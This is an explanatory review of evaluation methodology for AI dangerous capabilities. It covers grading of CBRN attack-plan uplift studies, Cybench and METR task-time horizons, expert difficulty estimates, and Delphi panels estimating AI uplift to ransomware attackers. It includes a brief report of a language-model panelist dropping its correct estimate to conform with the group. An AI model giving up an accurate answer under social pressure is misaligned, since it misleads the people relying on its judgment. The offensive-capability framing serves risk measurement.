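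The two panels disagreed about which kind of radiological plan was better. The technical experts gave a 28% chance of delivery to plans written with the model from the start and 17% to plans that people wrote alone and then revised with it. The operational experts gave 21% and 28%. These differences mostly cancelled out when the researchers combined the two kinds of plan, so the panels' apparent agreement is partly a coincidence.

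Comparing fields is also risky, because different people graded them. Experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction, and the share rated as good as an expert's or better was 69% for chemical plans and 19% for biological ones. The model may have been much better at chemistry, or the biologists may have been stricter. Differences in strictness are less likely to explain the gap between radiological plans (68%) and nuclear ones (26%), since mostly the same experts graded both.

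### Random errors and shared errors

Averaging works well against random errors, such as misreading a line or being in a generous mood. Each grader's score can be split into three parts:

score = right score + error that all the graders share + grader's own random error

If the shared error is b, the random errors have standard deviation σ, and n graders each make independent random errors, the average squared error of their mean score is

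b² + σ²/n

More graders shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. For example, with a shared error of 1 point and random errors of 2 points, the typical error (the square root of that sum) is:

| Graders | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 |

An adjudicator helps when one grader has made an unusual mistake. Suppose a plan deserves 8 for accuracy, but one expert gives it 8 and the other gives it 2, for an average of 5. If the adjudicator also gives it 8, the average rises only to 6, while the median is 8. But sometimes the expert who gives a 2 is the only one to have noticed a fatal flaw, and then the average, unlike the median, at least partly reflects the low score.

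When both experts make the same mistake, they agree, so no adjudicator steps in. An adjudicator with the same training wouldn't help either. Using experts with different training, as Amazon did, makes a shared mistake less likely, but someone then has to decide which group to believe, as the biological plans show.

Shared errors do less harm when the researchers compare plans written with and without the model. If every expert overrates every plan by 2 points, both groups' averages rise by 2 and the difference stays the same. Random errors also matter little in this comparison. If two experts grade each of a group's 45 plans, independent random errors of 2 points would typically shift the group's average by about 0.2 points. The researchers counted a difference as important only if it was at least 1 point.

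The comparison can still be biased if the shared error favours one group. Language models write fluently, and experts may give fluent plans too much credit even if they don't know who wrote them. Gupta and colleagues don't report checking whether the experts could guess which plans involved the model.

An error that experts share directly biases their estimates of a plan's chance of success. This may have affected the chemical ratings. The technical experts put the chance of delivery and the chance of mass casualties both at about 11%, which implies that nearly every attack that released a chemical would harm at least 100 people. In the historical database the researchers used, 214 chemical plots led to the use of a chemical, and 11 of those (about 5%) caused that many casualties. This doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, because the fictional attackers were aiming for mass casualties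 and many real ones weren't.

Gupta and colleagues say the most fundamental limit of their study is that its ratings of the plans' feasibility are projections, which no one has tested against real outcomes or ever should. The researchers also did not use seed questions to find out which experts gave better estimates, so each rating had the same weight in the average.

They suggest that AI models could do some of the grading in future, with experts checking the results, because using so many experts is expensive. At RAND, a policy research organisation, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried automated grading on laboratory protocols and concluded that they needed to study the grader's accuracy more rigorously (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*). Such graders are usually tested on whether they agree with human experts, so a grader that agreed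 perfectly would also repeat any mistake the experts share.

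## Difficulty ratings measured on people and estimated by experts

A test score means little without knowing how hard the items are, even if the answer key and grading are perfect. Developers can measure how long people take on the items, count how many people get them right, or ask experts to estimate the difficulty. Cyber tests mostly use completion times, and question-and-answer tests mostly use success rates. Both use expert estimates where those measurements are missing.

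### First-solve times in Cybench

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams of security specialists look for a secret string, the flag, that the organisers have hidden behind a security flaw. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave eight AI models 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Each task's difficulty rating was its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

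Other test sets had relied on points that the organisers assigned before anyone tried the tasks. Such points are expert guesses, and they aren't comparable across competitions. Zhang and colleagues judged that a task with the top rating in one university-level set was about as hard as a Cybench task with a first-solve time of 45 minutes, which is much easier than Cybench's hardest.

First-solve time predicted the models' results well. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes, and no model solved any of the longer ones. This cutoff was less sharp when the researchers split the tasks into smaller questions. Given those questions, three attempts and a more flexible terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes. Runs without the smaller questions stopped after 15 steps, which probably hurt the models most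 on long tasks.

### What the competition clock records

The fastest team is a poor guide to the typical one. Suppose a task takes a typical team two hours, and about two-thirds of teams need between one and four hours. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the fastest time depends heavily on how many teams try:

| Teams that try the task | Typical fastest time (minutes) |
|---|---|
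| 1 | 120 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 13 |

Cybench rates a task's difficulty by how long the fastest team took to solve it, and the competitions it draws on had between about 500 and 4,500 teams. A model that solves an "11-minute" task may therefore have done something that takes an ordinary professional an hour or more. Treating these times as typical makes models look weaker than they are.

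However, Zhang and colleagues' method tends to overstate how long tasks took to solve. They counted from when the organisers released a task, or when the competition began, rather than from when a team started work on it. A team that spent five hours on other tasks and then solved one in ten minutes would get a time of five hours and ten minutes for it. For the 17 tasks from the largest competition, they looked only at the eight teams that had solved everything, so a faster solve by any other team didn't count.

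Two of the 40 times are estimates. For one of them, the organisers announced the task's first solves 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. They had released a second wave of tasks at the four-hour mark without saying which tasks were in it. Because this task was labelled easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed it belonged to the second wave and recorded its time as 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, its time would be more than five times as long.

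Competitions also differ from real attacks. Competitors know there is a flaw to find, and they can share the work among teammates. Each task usually tests one skill, whereas a real attacker may have to combine several flaws while defenders try to stop them.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human times to describe what a model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. They fit this curve to each model's results:

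p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so if every human time is half its true value, the horizon will be too.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to five sets of cyber and command-line tasks. The best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of about six minutes, roughly a tenth of what METR had found for software. Peters suspects that much of the gap comes from using first-solve times, which also served as the anchor for the other competition tasks. A reader objected that these times reflect the fastest group rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this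 could be a significant cause. But the models also had only 15 to 25 tool calls per competition task, and they may be worse at this kind of work.

Later studies had more input from professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research involved ten security experts in a study with 291 tasks. The study estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens lengthened its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, so even with careful human timing, the result depends on other choices such as the token budget.

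### How many tasks have measured times

METR's suite includes tasks from HCAST, a collection that covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own set of cyber tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. All of these sets mix measured times with estimates:

| Task set | Tasks | Measured on people | Estimated |
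|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 38, from competition records | 2 |
| METR's suite in 2025 | 169 | 148 | 21 |
| HCAST tasks in that suite | 97 | About 76 | 21 |
| AISI's narrow cyber suite | Not stated | Over a third | The rest |
| Peters's four sets other than Cybench | 512 | A few short ones | Nearly all, mostly with AI help |

Peters, a software engineer, relied more on AI as the tasks got longer and more complex. AISI's suite is also weak on the longest tasks, with only six that take eight hours or more and few human timings for them. Newer models fail almost none of the suite's tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt.

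A measured time still depends on which attempts the researchers count. On HCAST and a second set of long tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures because some people lacked the right expertise and the pay scheme encouraged others to give up early. But a person who works for six hours and fails has shown that the task can take more than six hours. Leaving out such attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

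Measured difficulty also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', presumably because models also lack background knowledge of the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that its task times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

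Skill makes a similar difference in security competitions. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took an average of three hours on one task and experts took 37 minutes. The groups were small, and times varied a lot within them. Among people of intermediate skill, the standard deviation was larger than the average time of 1.7 hours.

### How close the estimates come

AISI says its experts' time estimates could be too high or too low, but it doesn't compare them with measured times on the tasks that have both. Two tests of office work include that comparison.

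For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test based on work in banking, consulting and law, experts completed 96 tasks they had not written or reviewed. The estimated times for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the actual times averaged 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. The paper gives the error as 33%, apparently because it compares the actual times with the average estimate for the whole test, 1.82 hours.

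In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional underestimated how long the tasks would take, expecting 12.5 hours on average when analysts took more than 18. The professional had pictured someone working efficiently on a familiar job, while the analysts also had to follow detailed scoring guides and prepare presentations. The estimates ranged only from 8 to 16 hours and the actual times from 6.5 to 35, so the estimates for some tasks were off by more than the difference between the averages.

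These average errors are small compared with the gap between contractors and maintainers. AISI estimated in February 2026 that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an error as large as the one in FrontierFinance equals about two and a half months of progress. However, both tests involve office work, so they don't show whether security experts can estimate the difficulty of an unfamiliar ten-hour attack as accurately.

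Experts may also err more on some tasks than on others. Kwa and colleagues found this with SWE-bench Verified, a software test for which engineers had estimated how long each fix would take someone who knew the code a little. Judged against the times METR's contractors took, the engineers underestimated the easiest tasks most. Such errors distort the measured trend in model ability as well as its level, because weaker models solve mainly the easy tasks.

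AISI also estimates that one of its cyber ranges, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take an expert 14 hours. In the best run by early 2026, a model completed 22 steps, which AISI equates to about 6 of those hours. That is 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the estimated time.

### Counting how many people succeed

Time is less useful for a question that an expert either can or can't answer. The simplest difficulty rating for such a question is the share of people who get it right, and an expert baseline is the average of those shares over the whole test. If virologists average 40%, the test is hard for them, and a model that scores 45% has done better than their average.

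These ratings are very rough when they come from small groups, especially for single items. If three of five experts answer an item correctly, the measured success rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If 30 of 50 did, it would still run from 45% to 74%. When a developer sorts items into easy, medium and hard based on five people's answers, the sorting is partly due to chance.

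Averaging over many items helps only up to a point, because people differ in skill. If experts' scores on a long test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five experts will typically be off by about 7 points, however many questions they answer, and the average of 30 experts will be off by about 3.

A larger sample doesn't help if the people are the wrong ones. For example, a test might cover five specialisms equally, with experts scoring 60% in their own field and 25% in each of the other four. If each expert answers only questions in their own field, the baseline is 60%. If everyone answers everything, it is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 32%. A model that scores 45% is well below the first baseline and above the second, although the questions and the experts are the same.

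Difficulty ratings also depend on the tools people may use, which change quickly. RAND tested people on capture-the-flag tasks and let them use the best chatbots of August 2025. Even technical users with eight hours found the harder tasks very difficult. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of the tasks with AI agents. A success rate from 2025 still describes what people could do with a chatbot, but it greatly underestimates what a novice can do with an agent.

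### Asking judges about a borderline candidate

Exam boards have long asked experts to estimate how other people will do on a test. Many set pass marks with the Angoff method, named after the American test researcher William Angoff, who described the version most boards use in a 1971 footnote. Judges picture candidates who are just good enough to pass and estimate what share of them would answer each item correctly. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* explains that the board then adds up each judge's estimates and averages the totals across judges.

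For a three-item test, one judge might estimate 80%, 60% and 40%, which adds up to 1.8 marks, and another might estimate 70%, 50% and 30%, which adds up to 1.5. The average is 1.65, which the board would round to a pass mark of 2. A developer who asks virologists what score a science undergraduate would get on a test is asking for much the same judgment.

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested whether judges can do this. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on each item of a 50-item science test. The teachers predicted the whole group's results better than those of borderline students, but they weren't very accurate for either. Weapons specialists lack the teachers' advantage of having taught the people whose answers they predict, and a virologist may not have worked with a beginner for years.

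In a 1997 study, Impara and Plake found that teachers were good at judging which items were harder than others but poor at judging how many students would get each one right. The distinction matters when a safety threshold is based on predicted scores. With random errors of about 15 percentage points per item, the predicted average for 50 items would typically be off by only 2 points. But if the judges overestimate the success rate on every item by 10 points, the predicted average and any threshold based on it will be 10 points too high.

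Studies that report only correlations can miss this problem. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges a rating scale marked with sample items whose real difficulty was known. The judges' average ratings had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.73 with the test items' actual difficulty, which accounts for about half of the variation between items. Such ratings are useful for putting items in order, but a correlation stays the same if every rating is 20 points too high, so it doesn't show whether a pass mark based on the ratings would be right.

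Many panels estimate difficulty more than once. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes how judges for some British vocational exams make their first estimates alone at home, then meet to discuss how hard the items are and may estimate again. Discussion can help a judge who has misread a question, but it is less likely to help when all the judges have forgotten what beginners find difficult.

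Real test results, like those behind Hoffman's sample items, can correct the overall level of experts' difficulty estimates as well as their order. But getting those results requires testing the right people on at least some of the items, and developers who ask experts about novices often do so to avoid that expense. None of these studies involved CBRN or cyber tests, so it is unknown how well specialists in those fields can predict a novice's score.

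### When people and models find different things hard

All these ratings describe difficulty for people. A developer who treats failure on an easy test as evidence that a model can't do harder laboratory work assumes that tasks harder for people are also harder for the model.

On average, the time a task takes people roughly predicts how hard it is for models. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. But Kwa and colleagues found that tasks of the same human length varied widely in difficulty for models. At a given length, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or an environment that changes while the model works. AISI likewise reports that models struggle with some cyber tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

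The relationship between human time and difficulty for models also changes with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that people spend much of a short task getting started. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks and found that people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

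This makes Cybench's results harder to interpret, because the line between solved and unsolved tasks was at 11 minutes. If cyber tasks are like METR's, a 25-minute task may be hardly any harder for a model than a 5-minute one, and a developer should hesitate to treat the difference as a safety margin.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried working backwards, from the models' results to human times. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, using item response theory, a method from educational testing:

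p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. On METR's tasks, b accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and people took about 2.3 times as long for each extra unit of b. Liu and colleagues then used that relationship to predict times for Cybench. The predictions were within a factor of two of the first-solve time on 92% of the tasks but accounted for only 45% of the variation.

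These results are hard to reconcile with Peters's tenfold gap. If models found a 6-minute Cybench task as hard as a 60-minute METR task, the predictions should have been about ten times too long. But Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because they couldn't estimate its difficulty reliably. This removed the tasks hardest for models, including any that people had solved quickly.

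Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to guess how long an expert would take on each Cybench task. Like the teachers in 1997, the models got the order of difficulty roughly right but the level wrong. Their guesses were consistently too long. Some of that error may come from the comparison, because the models guessed an expert's time and the researchers checked those guesses against the fastest team's time.

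## Delphi and IDEA panels that worked from cyber benchmark tasks

Cybench's tasks have also helped security experts estimate how much more likely a criminal group's attack would be to succeed if the group had an AI model that could solve a given task. Nobody can look up this increase or test it on real victims, so SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, asked panels of experts to estimate it using the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method.

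The panels took the correctness of each task's answer and the task's difficulty as given, and estimated the risk that followed. Even so, they appear to be the closest that published work has come to using structured expert judgment on cyber evaluations. They also show what happens to experts' estimates when they see one another's.

### How a Delphi panel works

According to *The Ecological System of Innovation* (2021), researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. A facilitator sends every panel member the same question and background material. Each member answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and main arguments, and they all answer again. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats anonymity as essential, because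 without it the most senior member could set the answer in the first round.

Panels commonly stop when no expert changes an answer or after a number of rounds fixed in advance, according to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023). Other panels stop when they reach consensus, but some experts can still disagree with the rest at that point. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) used a five-point scale and defined consensus as the middle half of the answers spanning no more than one point, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5. A panel would meet both conditions if eight of ten experts answered 4 and the other two answered 1.

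The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) does not require consensus. Experts study the question and answer it alone, see and discuss one another's answers, then answer again. The analyst averages the final estimates. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, test arguments and share evidence. They cite a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues in which discussion made experts' answers more accurate.

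### Learning or giving in

The main objection to Delphi is that experts may converge because they want to fit in, or because they assume the majority knows better. Suppose five bakers estimate how many beginners ruin their first loaf. Four say 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, and the fifth, who teaches beginners, says 80%. The fifth baker's reasons might persuade the others to move up towards 80%, or the fifth might give in and drop to about 35%. The estimates end up closer together either way, so the narrower spread doesn't show whether the panel has learned anything.

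When experts give in to the group, the panel can look more certain without being more accurate. For example, if every expert moves a quarter of the way towards the group's average, the spread shrinks by a quarter but the average stays the same. If only the outlier moves, the average also shifts towards the majority, which makes the result worse whenever the outlier was right.

*Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) describes a version of Delphi in which the organisers ask members in each round to bring their opinions within the middle half of the answers, so agreement mostly shows that members followed the instructions.

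*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, cites some evidence for Delphi from work by Rowe and Wright, in which Delphi groups forecast more accurately than unstructured ones. But an unstructured meeting is a weak comparison, because loud or senior people can dominate it. To find out whether the later rounds help, a researcher has to compare the experts' final estimates with their first ones. The review also overstates the case for anonymity by claiming that it eliminates groupthink, since an anonymous expert can still see that everyone else gave a much lower number.

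Repeated rounds also take time, and people drop out. If dissenters leave first, agreement will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* concludes that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

### SaferAI's pilot

For their pilot, Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts from think tanks, universities, research labs and governments. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two more left halfway through the two-hour online workshop. Seven answered every question. The researchers excluded responses from two people who had misread the question, so the published estimates for the three hardest tasks come from only five people.

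In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money. The panel estimated the chance that the group succeeds at one step, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put that chance at 25% for a group without an AI model.

The researchers picked five Cybench tasks with first-solve times (how long the fastest human team took) from 7 minutes to 5 hours 30 minutes. For each task, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task. They spent half of that time reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing, and the rest making a final estimate.

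Murray and colleagues report that the experts put the attackers' chance of success at 30–35% with the models of that time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Those ranges hide a deep split between the two groups, as the averages of their individual estimates show (in %):

| First-solve time of the hardest task the model can solve | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final |
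|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30 | 28 | 42 | 27 |
| 42 minutes | 43 | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40 | 39 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52 | 58 | 34 | 33 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70 | 72 | 38 | 38 |

For the hardest of the five tasks, three panelists gave final estimates of 70% or 75%, and two gave 38%. Nobody gave an estimate between 40% and 65%, so the range describes an average that matched no panelist's estimate.

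Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks were too tidy to be much evidence about real malware, which has to handle many connected problems at once. The group's members added that few people know how to use a language model well for this kind of work. Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's figures as a conservative lower bound, but those figures are the estimates of two people and could as easily be too high as too low.

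The pilot also gives a little evidence on conformity. On the four-hour task, Group A's estimates narrowed from a range of 40% to 60% to a range of 55% to 60%, and both remaining members of Group B ended on 33%. Yet the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Since estimates converged within each group while the groups moved apart, at least one group must have been converging on a wrong answer. The discussions may not have caused the split, because the groups had different members from the start. By the fourth task, though, even the first estimates came after three rounds of discussion with the same few colleagues.

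Discussion did help with misunderstandings. One member of Group B first answered 75% for the easiest task, when the others' answers were between 25% and 35%, and then revised it to 30%. The same person's first estimate for the next, harder task was 25.1%, so the 75% probably came from a misreading.

The experts also pointed out that the question didn't specify how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, or whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some admitted they felt tempted to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. More time might have reduced these problems, but it wouldn't necessarily have settled the groups' disagreement about what competition tasks measure.

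### Fifty estimates from each expert

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals steal and encrypt its data and demand payment. The researchers broke the risk into ten factors, such as the number of criminal groups, how often each one attacks, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage.

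For each factor, the experts considered five tasks from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They made 50 judgments in all, and for each they gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They made these judgments in their own time, discussed the results in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters, and then made the judgments again. Each person had to give about 400 numbers over the two rounds, which helps explain why 34 people declined the invitation or never took it up.

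The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the tasks got harder. The researchers saw no such trend for probabilities, and they note that this may be because a probability that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. In the pilot, however, the spread of one probability grew from 25.5–30% on the easiest task to 38–75% on the hardest. With so few people in either study, the difference between the two could easily be due to who took part.

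Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if the disagreement made them doubt themselves. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, since a lone expert who is right has good reason to give a narrow range. The researchers acknowledge that the whole panel might be far from the truth, in which case being close to the average would not indicate accuracy.

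A few answers suggest that the workload lowered the quality of the estimates. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that an AI model hinders the criminals. The researchers suspect that the expert overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same number for all five tasks on one factor.

The human panel covered only one of the study's nine attack scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts, and had one human expert look for implausible values. On the scenario both panels covered, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the total risk was more than ten times lower in some comparisons. The researchers advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

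### What the panels took as given

Both studies needed the tasks in order of difficulty, because the experts made each estimate assuming that the model could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. In the pilot, that order came from Cybench's first-solve times, and the experts had doubts about it. They noted that a task can take a long time because it is tedious or depends on obscure knowledge. One of them thought the two-hour task needed less creativity than the 42-minute one and gave it a lower estimate, 40% instead of 45%. Another wondered whether the two-hour solve time was misleading. These remarks amount to informal difficulty ratings, but the researchers didn't collect ratings or change the order.

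BountyBench had no measure that ranked its tasks reliably, so for the follow-up, Murray and colleagues had a language model rank them in four ways. It scored each task's difficulty, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest task left, and repeatedly picked the hardest. The researchers merged the four lists by giving each task points for its place in each list. As a check, one security expert then ranked some of the tasks by difficulty, but the nine-member panel took no part.

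The ranking of tasks by difficulty may still be wrong in places. When Claude took the experts' role, it sometimes expected a model that could solve a harder task to be less useful to criminals than one that could solve only an easier task. This makes no sense if the ranking is right, because the more capable model can solve both. The researchers think Claude may have been distracted by how relevant each task was to the attack, or that its judgment of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking.

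Such mistakes carry through to the risk estimate. In the pilot, the experts' average final estimate of the chance of a successful attack was 35% for a model that could do the two-hour task and 48% for one that could do the four-hour task. If a faulty check credited a model with the four-hour task when it could do only the two-hour one, the estimate would rise by 13 points, however carefully the experts had reasoned.

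Neither study describes using seed questions. Both weighted the experts equally, since the pilot took a simple average and the follow-up drew on each expert's answers equally often. Both relied on the experts' careers as evidence of expertise, and the follow-up also relied on their participation in similar studies.

### Agreement among 272 experts

A bigger panel gives a better view of where experts agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, with 272 experts from 37 countries. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the comments explaining them. 214 people completed all three rounds.

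Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of the experts rating within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% choosing the median itself (the supplement says 50%). When rating a group's vulnerability to a risk, the experts reached consensus 81% of the time if the median was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of the time if it was "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that contrast comes from the definition. A median of 5 out of 5 requires at least half the experts to have answered 5, so those ratings are already close to consensus, whereas a median of 3 is possible even if hardly anyone answered 3. The experts may well have been surer about the extremes, but the percentages exaggerate the difference.

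The experts still disagreed about priorities after three rounds. Each chose up to three risks that most concerned them, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. When judging severity, they disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues say Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them. They describe no seed questions, and they warn that their panelists, as specialists in AI risk, may be worse calibrated than people with a record of accurate forecasts.

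### Replacing the experts with language models

In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in the process, including the facilitator, with language models. Each panel had five members, all running on the same model but instructed to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The attraction is speed, since a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months, while the models took under half an hour to rerun each of the human studies used for comparison. Fritz had also contributed to SaferAI's follow-up, one of the studies they tried to reproduce.

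Since nobody knows an attacker's true chance of success, the researchers first tested the panels on something they could check: how often various AI agents succeed on three cyber benchmarks. They hid one result at a time, described the agents, showed the panel the remaining results, and asked it to estimate the missing one. These are the results for the two most advanced models:

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true results, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Average error, GPT-5.1 (points) | Average error, Opus 4.1 (points) | Error from guessing the average of the other results (points) |
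|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels therefore predicted the level of the results correctly, as well as their order. The BountyBench correlations slightly overstate the panels' skill, because agents are far better at repairing flaws than at finding them, and anyone who knows that can separate the high results from the low ones. Within a single type of task, the correlation was about 0.7.

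The models could have been recalling published scores, so Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the Cybench results with no other information. Their average errors rose to 13 points for Opus 4.1 and 19 for GPT-5.1, which means recall alone can't explain the good estimates. But the panels' estimates did depend heavily on the agents' identities. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero.

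The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each member gave a range of plausible values along with its estimate, but the true value fell within that range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers caution against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

These hidden results work much like seed questions, and there were 73 for each model. But Lorenz and Fritz used them only to check the panels, not to weight members by their scores. The check also used only one round of estimates, so it doesn't show whether Delphi's feedback makes a panel more accurate.

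GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both predicted the benchmark results well, with about equal accuracy, but they disagreed about attackers. In the ransomware scenario, the baseline was 10 criminal groups. For a model that could solve the hardest task, the human panel's median estimate was 30 groups, GPT-5.1's was 27, and Opus 4.1's was 175. Because the two had similar accuracy on the benchmark, that accuracy is no reason to prefer one estimate over the other. GPT-5.1's estimate was closer to the human panel's, which might itself be wrong.

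The comparison with SaferAI's pilot has the same weakness. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of Group A's on average, but the two human groups were about 17 points apart, so the model's estimates can't also have been close to the other group's.

### An ambiguous question and a lone dissenter

Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement between the human and language-model panels to the wording of a question. The follow-up study had asked its experts to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The background sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human panel started from $550,000, but four of the five members of each language-model panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, which was a fair reading of the question. When the researchers reworded it to ask about victims who pay, every member started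 within 6% of $550,000.

Each panel had one dissenter. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the dissenter had read the question as the researchers intended and answered $575,000. The panel then received feedback that its average was $254,000 and that one expert was notably higher. The dissenter cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining only that it was an outlier and should come down. The dissenter in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and pointed out that the others had probably mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

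The Opus 4.1 case is what critics of Delphi worry about. The feedback was anonymous and nobody senior was in the room, yet the only member who had answered as intended changed their answer. If the other four members had kept their estimates, that change would have lowered the average from $254,000 to $194,000, further from the $550,000 starting point.

Feedback also made disagreement within a panel a poor guide to uncertainty. In the ransomware study, first estimates from members with different specialist roles running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, and feedback cut this to 0.5. Members with the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. As with the two groups in the pilot, participants ended up agreeing within a discussion but not across separate discussions. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round disagreement, or disagreement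 between different models, is a better sign of uncertainty than the spread of a panel's final answers.

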